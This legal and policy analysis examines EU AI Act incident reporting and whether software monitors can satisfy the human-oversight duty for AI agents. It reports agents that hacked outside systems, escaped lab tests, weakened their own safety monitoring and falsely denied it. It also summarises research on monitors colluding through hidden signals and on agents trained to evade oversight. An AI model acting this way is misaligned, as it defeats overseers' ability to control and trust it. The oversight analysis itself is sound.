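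OpenAI notified the AI Office after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July. It did not report another incident, in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift discussion forum. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious" fairly narrowly.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required the Hugging Face incident to be reported. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think it did but warn that future incidents may not be reportable. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably did not cover it, since it caused none of the listed harms. If they are right, OpenAI did not have to make the report through which the EU learned of the incident.

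The AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

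Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI told the government in September. According to Fischer and Presta, it did so a month after discovering the breach, by writing to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

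No AI-specific law appears to have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government. Article 55 would at most have required the company to report to the AI Office in Brussels, and California's definition would not have covered a breach that injured nobody.

The dates suggest that OpenAI took roughly two months to discover the breach and another month to disclose it. A 15-day deadline would have halved only the second delay, because such deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident. A developer with poor monitoring can therefore report very late without missing a deadline. Article 55 also requires providers to "keep track of" serious incidents, so the AI Office could still argue that a provider which barely looked for them had breached the Act.

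Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, which would suit a case like this. OpenAI could have told the government within a day or two which portal its agent had entered and when, then explained the cause later. The government could then have checked its own records while they were still recent.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News. OpenAI thought the behaviour could be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation for it.

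OpenAI probably did not have to report the incident under the EU definition, since it described no resulting death, damage or infringement. California's law comes closer to requiring a report, because the false denial could count as deceiving the developer. But the deception would count only if it was meant to get around the monitoring and the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that an agent misunderstanding its permissions does not show such a risk.

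An agent that weakens its own monitoring is worrying even when it causes no damage, because its next mistake will be harder to detect and the company may never learn of an incident it would have to report. Regulators have good reason to want to hear about such cases before anything else happens.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an event is a serious incident only if it leads to harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose framework the Commission tries to follow, calls an event that could have caused harm an AI hazard. The Act doesn't require companies to report hazards as serious incidents. If the recruiter catches the agent's 50 wrongful rejections a minute before the emails go out, nobody has lost a chance of a job, so Article 73 doesn't apply. The retailer may still have to tell the provider and the authority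 that the agent presents a risk. NIS2 is stricter because it also covers incidents capable of causing severe disruption.

It is also unclear whether companies must report an agent's escape from a laboratory test. The Act requires them to report serious incidents during planned trials of high-risk systems in real-world conditions, but nobody planned for the escaped agent to reach the real world, and the Act's research exemption may apply. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic as raising the question of whether the Act covers such escapes. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act extends that far.

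Harm can also be spread so thinly across companies that none of them recognises it. Suppose 12 retailers use the same office agent, and at each of them it unfairly rejects 30 women in a year. Each retailer might attribute its 30 rejections to chance. The software company would see a clear pattern in all 360 rejections, but only if the retailers sent it the data. Article 73 also doesn't require the software company to tell the developer of the underlying model, even if the fault lies in the model and affects other products.

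A single incident can involve several companies. According to Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. The laboratory ran the test, Google had developed the model, and the hacked companies held the records of what happened on their systems. If the law doesn't make one of them responsible for reporting the incident, each may leave it to the others.

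The last problem is that the Act does not require deployers to have internal procedures for reporting serious incidents, or to set out the responsibilities of management and other staff. Providers must do both in their quality management systems. The retailer must appoint competent people to oversee the agent, but it does not have to decide whom the recruiter should call on Monday, or who may suspend the agent if the HR director is on holiday. If the recruiter tells a manager who does nothing, staff may disagree about when the retailer became aware of the incident.

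### Proposals

Developers that sign the code of practice already have to do more. They must allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for dividing these responsibilities.

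Lawmakers could set a simpler rule requiring each deployer to name one person, with a deputy, who receives every serious alert, may suspend the system and decides whether to report. The retailer might be able to arrange this in an afternoon, and it could shorten the delay between receiving an alert and suspending the system. But a named person could become a scapegoat, so the deployer should remain legally responsible for reporting.

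The law could also define some reportable events by what the AI did instead of the damage it caused. A developer might have to report every time an agent entered an outside system without permission or disabled its own monitoring. This would cover near misses and escapes from tests, and it would give the developer less room to decide that an incident was not serious. The RubyGems case would have been easier to decide under such a rule, although OpenAI could still have disputed what its agents were allowed to do on a public website.

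Companies are making some changes voluntarily. In September, OpenAI announced a new internal framework for reporting incidents faster, in a post that also disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour. Soares reports that the researcher Harshvardhan Pandit suggested authorities scrutinise whether companies keep their commitments under the code, which include reporting cyber incidents and reassessing risks after serious ones. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil-society groups go further and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare. Such checks would help most with incidents that a provider has missed or played down.

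The main objection to broader reporting is that it would overwhelm regulators with trivial cases. The Commission wants to interpret the fundamental-rights category narrowly for the same reason. The unit that supervises advanced models had 36 staff in July, according to Stan. If 30 providers each reported 50 near misses a month, and each report took an official two hours, the 1,500 reports would take 3,000 hours. If each official works 150 hours a month, that would occupy 20 people, more than half the unit.

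This is a good argument against demanding a full report on every near miss, but it doesn't justify ignoring near misses. Providers could send full reports on the most serious tenth and a monthly count of the rest by type. The 150 full reports would take 300 hours, or two people's time. Providers would still choose which cases to describe in full, so the AI Office would need to request a few of the others at random and check them.

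How much to collect also depends on what the reports are for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that existing proposals have different policy goals and sometimes conflicting designs. An early-warning system needs many short reports, and companies will send more if they don't expect to be punished for what they disclose. Aviation has long used such a system, in which pilots and controllers report near misses confidentially. A system meant to hold companies to account needs fewer, fuller reports that an authority can use as evidence. The AI Act uses one report for both purposes, so companies deciding whether to mention a near miss have to consider that the authority reading the report can also fine them.

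## Whether an automated overseer can satisfy a human-oversight duty

The AI Act assigns human oversight to natural persons, although companies may use software for much of the monitoring of an AI system. A retailer whose automated overseer catches more errors than its recruiter might reasonably ask why it still needs the recruiter for oversight.

As the Act stands, software may assist the recruiter who oversees a recruitment agent, for example by pointing out that the agent has given low rankings to an unusual number of applicants with career gaps. It may also filter which of the agent's actions she sees, as long as she can look at the actions it leaves out. It may not replace her and leave the agent with no human overseer.

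### Software that assists the overseer

Article 14(3) does not require the oversight measures built into a high-risk system by its provider to wait for a person before acting, so a monitor that blocks an agent's suspicious email can be one of them. But because these measures exist so that natural persons can oversee the system, someone must be able to see what the monitor blocked, release the email if the block was wrong, and stop the agent if it was right.

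Several authors hold roughly this view. Kaptein and colleagues think a monitor that pauses an agent and requests a person's approval directly implements Article 14. Baum and colleagues link automatic tripwires and hand-offs to the overseer's ability to override and stop the system. Janssen similarly holds that records can be evidence of oversight but do not discharge the duty.

Bauer reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, but not that one be present all the time. The retailer could let its monitor block emails overnight and have a recruiter on call. Blocked emails can wait until she answers, but she could not stop a harmful email that the monitor lets through while she is asleep. Bauer also doubts that regulators can verify that a human is able to override the system. A rota may show who was on call, but not whether she could have stopped the agent in time.

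### Software that decides what the overseer sees

If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the monitor passes 100 of them to a human reviewer, the monitor determines which actions she considers. Kaptein and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because sending every action to a person would satisfy the wording of Article 14 but defeat its purpose. They treat human approval as a step that a monitor can request, and they think governance mainly consists of deciding when to request it, what to show the reviewer and what her approval then permits. For example, a reviewer who sees only the last of several steps may approve a harmless-looking email without knowing that the agent broke a rule in an earlier step.

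The wording of Article 14 limits filters, although it does not mention them. Overseers must be able to monitor the system properly and decide "in any particular situation" to disregard its output. The recruiter cannot overrule a rejection she has no way of finding. She therefore needs access to the actions the monitor did not flag, and she or a colleague must be able to change what it flags.

She also needs to check some of the unflagged actions, or she will learn what the monitor missed only from complaints. Suppose she checks 300 of the 9,900 unflagged actions at random and finds nothing harmful. If 1% of them were harmful, she would have had only about a 5% chance of finding none, so she can be fairly confident that the true share is lower. But a share just under 1% would still mean close to 99 harmful actions a day, so a clean sample suggests that the monitor is not failing badly without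 showing that no applicant was harmed.

### Software that replaces the overseer

Articles 14 and 26 both use the term "natural persons", which in EU law means human beings, as opposed to legal persons such as companies. Even a company cannot be the overseer. The retailer could hire an outside firm to do the work, but would have to assign the oversight to individuals there.

The qualifications the Act requires of overseers also suggest that they must be human. Software might be competent and, in the engineering sense, trained, but giving it authority is harder. An organisation can permit software to block an email, but an overseer under the Act may have to tell a manager to stop a whole recruitment drive, and the manager has to accept that. Under Article 14, overseers should also remain aware of their tendency to trust a machine too much, which would be an odd requirement if the overseer could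 be a machine.

A stadium could not count a second face-recognition program, however accurate, as one of the two people who must verify a biometric match. The general provisions also name natural persons, so the biometric rule does not imply that software may do the overseeing elsewhere. The biometric rule adds requirements for the number of people, the independence of their checks and the timing. This suggests that in other high-risk uses one competent person may be enough, and that the system may act before that person has checked the result.

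The Act's purpose gives more support to replacing human overseers with software. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks, and if software did this better than any person, a law that excluded it could leave people less safe. But oversight has other aims too. Recital 27 describes human agency and oversight as meaning that AI serves people, respects their dignity and autonomy, and remains under appropriate human control. A rejected applicant may want a person in charge even if the software makes fewer mistakes, because a person can listen to an unexpected explanation and make an exception. The EU's Court of Justice interprets laws by their wording, context and purpose, and it would be a large step to read "natural persons" as including programs because they had become good at oversight.

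Most writers assume that the overseer must be human. Baum and colleagues note that deployers must assign oversight to natural persons, and Baum and Laux define the overseer as a human. Nobody appears to have argued in print that software alone can satisfy Article 14 as now worded.

### No direct ruling

No court has decided the question, and neither the Commission nor a national authority appears to have published guidance on it. Nannini and colleagues found in April 2026 that the AI Office had issued nothing specifically on agents. The draft European standard on human oversight has a clause on cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real time, so its final version may indicate how much a provider can automate, but a standard cannot change who must carry out the oversight.

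The Court of Justice has come closest to answering this question in a 2022 judgment on airline passenger data (C-817/19). Police units in the EU run software that compares passengers with databases and risk criteria, and the governing directive requires them to review each match individually "by non-automated means". The Court noted that this review had found at least five out of six matches in 2018 and 2019 to be wrong. It held that authorities could not use self-learning systems that might change the assessment criteria without human review.

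The judgment concerns a different law with more explicit wording, but it suggests that the Court would read a requirement for human review literally, especially where a wrong match can lead to a search or an arrest. It would also make it harder for a company to defend using a monitor that rewrites its own rules.

### Oversight at machine speed

A payment agent can complete a harmful transfer in a fraction of a second, before a human could react. If only an automatic block can prevent the harm, a rule that relies on a person could fail to prevent it. Gardhouse and colleagues accept much of this premise. They think agents that work at superhuman speed are difficult to oversee, particularly when several agents and sub-agents interact, and they call it naive to assume that overseers can understand an agent's behaviour in real time. But they treat this as a flaw in Article 14 and do not claim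 that software can already replace the human overseer.

The case for removing human overseers comes mainly from American legal writing. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, cites the legal scholar Orly Lobel for the view that the law should remove humans from decisions in some areas, because their oversight causes more problems than it solves. Fagan applies a milder version to company directors. US corporate law lets directors rely on subordinates as long as they have good reason to trust them, and Fagan thinks this should cover algorithms too. If a company's tax software became better than its human specialists, the directors might only have to make sure it stayed better, for example by keeping it up to date.

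A calculator is easy to trust because its answers do not change and anyone can verify them. An automated overseer of AI agents has to judge situations that nobody listed in advance, and an update can suddenly change its judgment. A director's duties also mainly protect the company and its shareholders, who chose to invest, whereas Article 14 protects people like the applicants, who had no choice about the software. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, still requires every director to be a natural person, which limits Fagan's example in a way that suits the European rule. The directors may delegate nearly all of the checking, but they keep the office and its responsibility.

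Baum and Laux suggest a way for people to keep some control over systems that act too fast for them to intervene. A car's emergency brake acts before the driver can, but a person may be able to set its sensitivity beforehand, perhaps within limits fixed by law, and adjust it after seeing how it performs. They count this as a form of human control, but someone who set the sensitivity once and never checked it again would not meet their definition of a human overseer.

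Speed therefore justifies automatic intervention, but it is a weaker argument for having no human overseer. A person can still choose the limits, examine what the monitor did and stop the system when the limits turn out to be wrong. If even this is impossible, the Act may mean that the company should not use the system for a high-risk purpose. Baum and colleagues similarly think companies should wait to use high-risk agents if effective oversight depends on conditions that nobody can meet yet.

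### A monitor that can restrict but not permit

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal and technical system in which a responsible person writes rules for an agent before it acts. Software checks every proposed action against these rules and can allow it, deny it, forward it or escalate it to that person, while the most sensitive decisions stay with people.

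They compare the person who writes the rules to someone who sets in advance the prices at which to buy and sell shares. The trades happen later without anyone approving them, but they can fairly be attributed to whoever chose the prices. However, rules leave things out. An agent running an online shop might stay within a spending limit and deal only with approved partners while misleading customers about prices. The design therefore also lets a language model compare an action with a standard written in plain language, and escalate the action if it satisfies the rule but seems to break the standard.

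Blycha and colleagues expect to add a component that learns from the person's decisions on escalated cases. On its own, the component could narrow what the agent may do, escalate an action, or require a further approval, but it could never widen the agent's powers. For example, if the retailer's recruiter had refused every request by the agent to contact applicants' former employers, the component could start refusing such requests immediately. If she had always approved requests to move an interview by a day, the component could only propose a rule allowing them, which she would have to approve.

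If the learned component malfunctions or colludes with the agent, it may fail to stop a harmful action, but it cannot authorise an action that the rules forbid. This division is sensible because a mistaken refusal is usually easier to repair than a mistaken permission. However, an agent that suddenly loses its power to order medicine could harm a patient, and Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that wrongly restricting an agent may put its owner in breach of contract. They would therefore limit how far the component can narrow the agent's powers.

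The design fits Article 14 better than full replacement, since a person writes the rules and gives every approval. But the person's role could shrink over the years, because each new rule removes a type of request from the recruiter's queue. She might also approve the 40th proposed rule as casually as a tired reviewer approves a shortlist, and that approval would cover thousands of future actions. Blycha and colleagues concede that their system cannot guarantee the quality of a person's judgment. They plan simulations but have not yet tested how much harm the system would prevent.

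### Shared blind spots

An automated overseer may miss an agent's mistakes if both run on the same model, or on models trained on similar data, because it may make the same mistakes itself. For example, the retailer's agent might treat a career gap as a sign of unreliability, and a monitor built on the same model might fail to flag it.

Blycha and colleagues collect several findings that bear on whether an automated overseer is reliable. Panickssery and colleagues found that a language model used as an evaluator could recognise its own outputs and scored them higher than those of other models. Motwani and colleagues showed that AI agents could collude through signals hidden in ordinary-looking text. Greenblatt and colleagues tested having one copy of a model monitor another, which required extra safeguards in case the two copies cooperated. These findings do not show that monitors in commercial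 use behave this way, but they give a company reason to check whether a monitor does before relying on it.

The cost of shared blind spots can be worked out in a simple case. Suppose that two monitors each miss a share p of harmful actions, and that ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The share that both miss is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their misses are unrelated, 1% of harmful actions get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 5.5% get past both. The table adds a human reviewer who misses 40% of harmful actions, but whose misses are unrelated to the monitors' misses.

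| Added to a monitor that misses 10% | Misses on its own | Correlation | Both miss, per 1,000 harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor with unrelated blind spots | 10% | 0 | 10 |
| A monitor with partly shared blind spots | 10% | 0.5 | 55 |
| An identical copy | 10% | 1 | 100 |
| A human reviewer | 40% | 0 | 40 |

In this example, the mediocre human reviewer adds more protection than a second monitor that shares some of the first one's blind spots. This is one of the better practical arguments for keeping a person, because it holds even if people are not good at the task. But the reviewer would have to check the same actions as the second monitor, which is unrealistic when there are thousands a day. Her mistakes must also be independent of the first monitor's, and they may not be if she sees its verdict first.

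A company could get some of the same benefit by using a monitor from a different developer, as Blycha and colleagues suggest, and by adding fixed rules that don't use a model. Different developers often train on much of the same public text, so a monitor from another developer is not necessarily independent. The company could measure independence by running both systems on a few hundred known errors and counting how often they miss the same ones.

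Training may also create some blind spots. Nannini and colleagues list the risk that reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results, teaches an agent to evade oversight. An agent trained repeatedly against one monitor could learn what that monitor misses, even if the two started with different weaknesses.

### Who answers for the thresholds

Suppose the retailer's monitor pauses the agent whenever it is about to rank more than 20 applicants low for the same reason. Whoever chose the number 20 decided when the recruiter gets involved. Kaptein and colleagues treat such thresholds as choices for the organisation that uses the agent.

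The AI Act divides the responsibility between the provider and the retailer. The provider must identify the oversight measures before selling the system, so it is primarily responsible for any threshold it fixes in advance. If the instructions let the retailer choose any number from 10 to 30, the provider is responsible for the range and the retailer for the number it chooses. A retailer that found a way to set the threshold at 200, to spare its staff the interruptions, would not be following the instructions.

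It is less clear whether a deployer that writes its own rules for an agent makes a substantial modification, which would make the deployer a provider. Baum and colleagues leave this question open. It would be strange for a retailer to become a provider when it only wanted to make its agent more cautious. The provider can reduce the risk by describing in its original assessment which rules deployers may set.

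Baum and colleagues think both companies can be fully morally answerable for the same harm. They reject the idea that one company's responsibility reduces the other's. If the retailer's rules were reasonable but the software failed to apply them, the provider has to account for the failure, and the person who set the rules still owes the rejected applicants an explanation.

The risk is greatest when a monitor adjusts its own thresholds. If it learns from the recruiter's approvals, and she approves everything on busy days, it may gradually stop sending decisions to her for approval. Nobody would have decided to weaken the oversight, and each company could blame the other. A provider can prevent this by requiring a named person to approve any change that makes the monitor less strict, and by logging the old and new thresholds.

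### Whether the overseer is itself a regulated system

A monitor that only applies fixed rules is probably not an AI system under the Act, because the definition covers systems that infer how to generate their outputs. Recital 12 excludes systems that automatically carry out rules defined solely by people. A monitor that uses an AI model to assess emails infers, so it is an AI system or part of one.

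The monitor's status then depends on its purpose and how the provider sells it. If the software company includes the monitor in its recruitment agent, it must assess the two together. The question is harder if the retailer buys the monitor from another supplier. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on connected agents, a monitor that holds back rankings it considers unfair could count as part of the recruitment system because it influences decisions about people, while one that only stops emails with large attachments probably could not.

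Most monitors also seem to be safety components, which the Act defines as including components with a safety function for an AI system. But that status makes a monitor high-risk only in certain regulated products and in critical infrastructure such as electricity supply. A monitor that keeps an agent from overloading a power grid could therefore be high-risk, while the same supplier's monitor for an invoicing agent would not be. Recital 55 also excludes components that serve only cybersecurity in critical infrastructure.

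Software that monitors the human overseers may be regulated more strictly than software that monitors the agent. Annex III covers AI systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour. If the retailer used an AI system to plant errors in the recruiter's queue and rate how well she caught them, the retailer might be using a second high-risk system to supervise the first.

If the monitor is high-risk, Article 14 applies to it too, so a person must be able to oversee it. This makes it hard to replace people with monitors. Adding a second monitor to oversee the first would only move the duty to the second. The Act does not forbid one person from overseeing both the agent and its monitor, which is probably what most companies will want, but that person would have to understand both systems.

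### Algorithmic trading

Financial regulators dealt with automated systems too fast for people to supervise long before AI agents existed. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, before the market opened an internal system had sent staff 97 emails referring to an error, and nobody acted on them. The firm had nothing in place that stopped the orders when staff did not respond.

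The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 gives software and people different tasks. Software must check each order before it reaches the market and block or cancel any outside set price limits. Firms must also cap the value and volume of orders and the number of messages their systems send. If a strategy repeats itself too many times, the system must disable it until a designated staff member switches it back on.

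The trader in charge of the algorithm must monitor the trading in real time, as must staff in a risk function that does not report to that trader and can challenge them. Their systems must generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. The firm must also have a kill function that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders.

The five-second limit applies to the alert, and the regulation requires a human response as soon as possible after it without setting a fixed deadline. An algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second could send 5,000 before the alert is due, so the firm depends on the automatic limits to contain the damage until someone reacts. The firm may let a trader submit an order that the limits have blocked only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must verify the exception and a designated individual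 must authorise it.

Much of this would suit AI agents. The software can stop an action by itself, but a named person has to lift the stop. This is close to the design by Blycha and colleagues. The second check would also suit the retailer, because its hiring manager wants to fill the vacancy.

The limits themselves transfer less well. Price and volume are numbers that a computer can check in microseconds, and a firm can say fairly precisely how much it is willing to lose, but there is no comparable number for an unfair rejection. Trading firms also bear much of the loss when their algorithms fail, as Knight Capital did, so they have a strong reason to set tight limits. A retailer may never notice the good applicants its agent turned away. Cancelling unexecuted orders leaves a trader in a reasonably clear position, although completed trades remain. An agent stopped halfway through its work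 may leave a lot for people to sort out.

### Driverless vehicles

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. Each vehicle needs "technical supervision", which the law defines as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve certain manoeuvres. This person does not have to watch the vehicle constantly. The vehicle must be able to drive itself within its area.

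The vehicle must stop safely when it cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, for example because a parked lorry blocks the lane and the line beside it is solid. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data she needs to judge it. If she approves, the vehicle carries it out. She can also propose a manoeuvre herself, but the vehicle must check it and refuse if it would endanger anyone.

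In a minimal-risk state under the law, the vehicle is stopped in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. It must enter this state on its own if it reaches the limits of its abilities or loses its radio connection to the supervisor. Either the supervisor or the automated system can therefore stop the vehicle, but an unusual manoeuvre requires both.

Article 14 does not apply directly to road vehicles, which the AI Act largely leaves to the EU's own vehicle rules. The German law is still a useful model because it keeps a natural person as supervisor without expecting her to brake the vehicle remotely. Its treatment of lost connections is also worth copying. For example, a recruitment agent could stop sending emails whenever its monitor or human overseer becomes unreachable. Another provision worth copying requires the vehicle's owner to insure the supervisor's liability as well.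 A similar requirement for AI systems would give some protection to an overseer who might otherwise be blamed for a failure she could not prevent.

The model works partly because a road vehicle has a recognisable safe state and a limited operating area. Authorities approve both the vehicle and the area before anyone rides in it, whereas most providers under the AI Act assess their own systems. An office agent can move between email, payments and personnel files in a minute, and whether stopping it is harmful may depend on which of these it is using. A company could imitate an operating area by limiting the agent to a short list of tools and tasks, but the agent would then lose some of the flexibility for which the company bought it.

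A supervisor who does not watch constantly also depends on the vehicle to detect when it needs help. Cars can often detect problems such as a blocked lane or a failed sensor, but an agent that discriminates against applicants may not detect that anything is wrong. The trading rules are the better guide for such errors because they require continuous and independent human monitoring.

### Certifying automated overseers

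If the present law does not allow software to be the overseer, lawmakers could amend it to let a deployer assign oversight to an automated system that an independent body has tested and certified. Nobody appears to have proposed this in print for Article 14. Blycha and colleagues propose that governments run or recognise registries that tie each AI agent to an identified person or company, but they would still have a responsible person handle approvals. Amending Article 14 would need a vote of Parliament and the Council, because neither a standard nor Commission guidance can remove the words "natural persons".

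The best argument for letting an automated overseer satisfy the duty is that software is much easier to test than people. A certifier could run an overseer on 10,000 recorded actions, 500 of them harmful, and publish how many harmful actions it caught and how many harmless ones it blocked, then repeat the test after every update. By contrast, Mitchell and colleagues observe that companies and lawmakers keep prescribing human oversight while rarely asking whether it is possible in a given system. In hiring, for example, a certified overseer with a known error rate might protect applicants better than a recruiter whose error rate nobody has measured.

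However, a certificate describes performance on a test, and an agent in use will meet situations the test did not include. Developers might tune their overseers to the test, or train agents that happen to exploit what the certified overseer misses. If one overseer became the market leader, thousands of companies would share its blind spots. The certificate would also go out of date whenever the agent changed.

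A more basic objection is that an automated overseer cannot be held responsible. Nobody can question it about its motives, discipline it or expect it to resign rather than approve something wrong. Lawmakers could partly address this by making the deployer strictly liable for whatever the overseer missed. That would compensate some of the people harmed, but it would not give anyone at the company the job of noticing that the agent should not be screening applicants at all.

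A more modest reform would certify automated overseers as tools for human overseers. Standards could set a minimum detection rate, a maximum false-alarm rate and a test for shared blind spots, and the deployer would still put a person in charge of the tool. Lawmakers would not have to amend Article 14 for this. The retailer could then buy a monitor with published test results, and its recruiter could estimate how many harmful actions the monitor had failed to show her.
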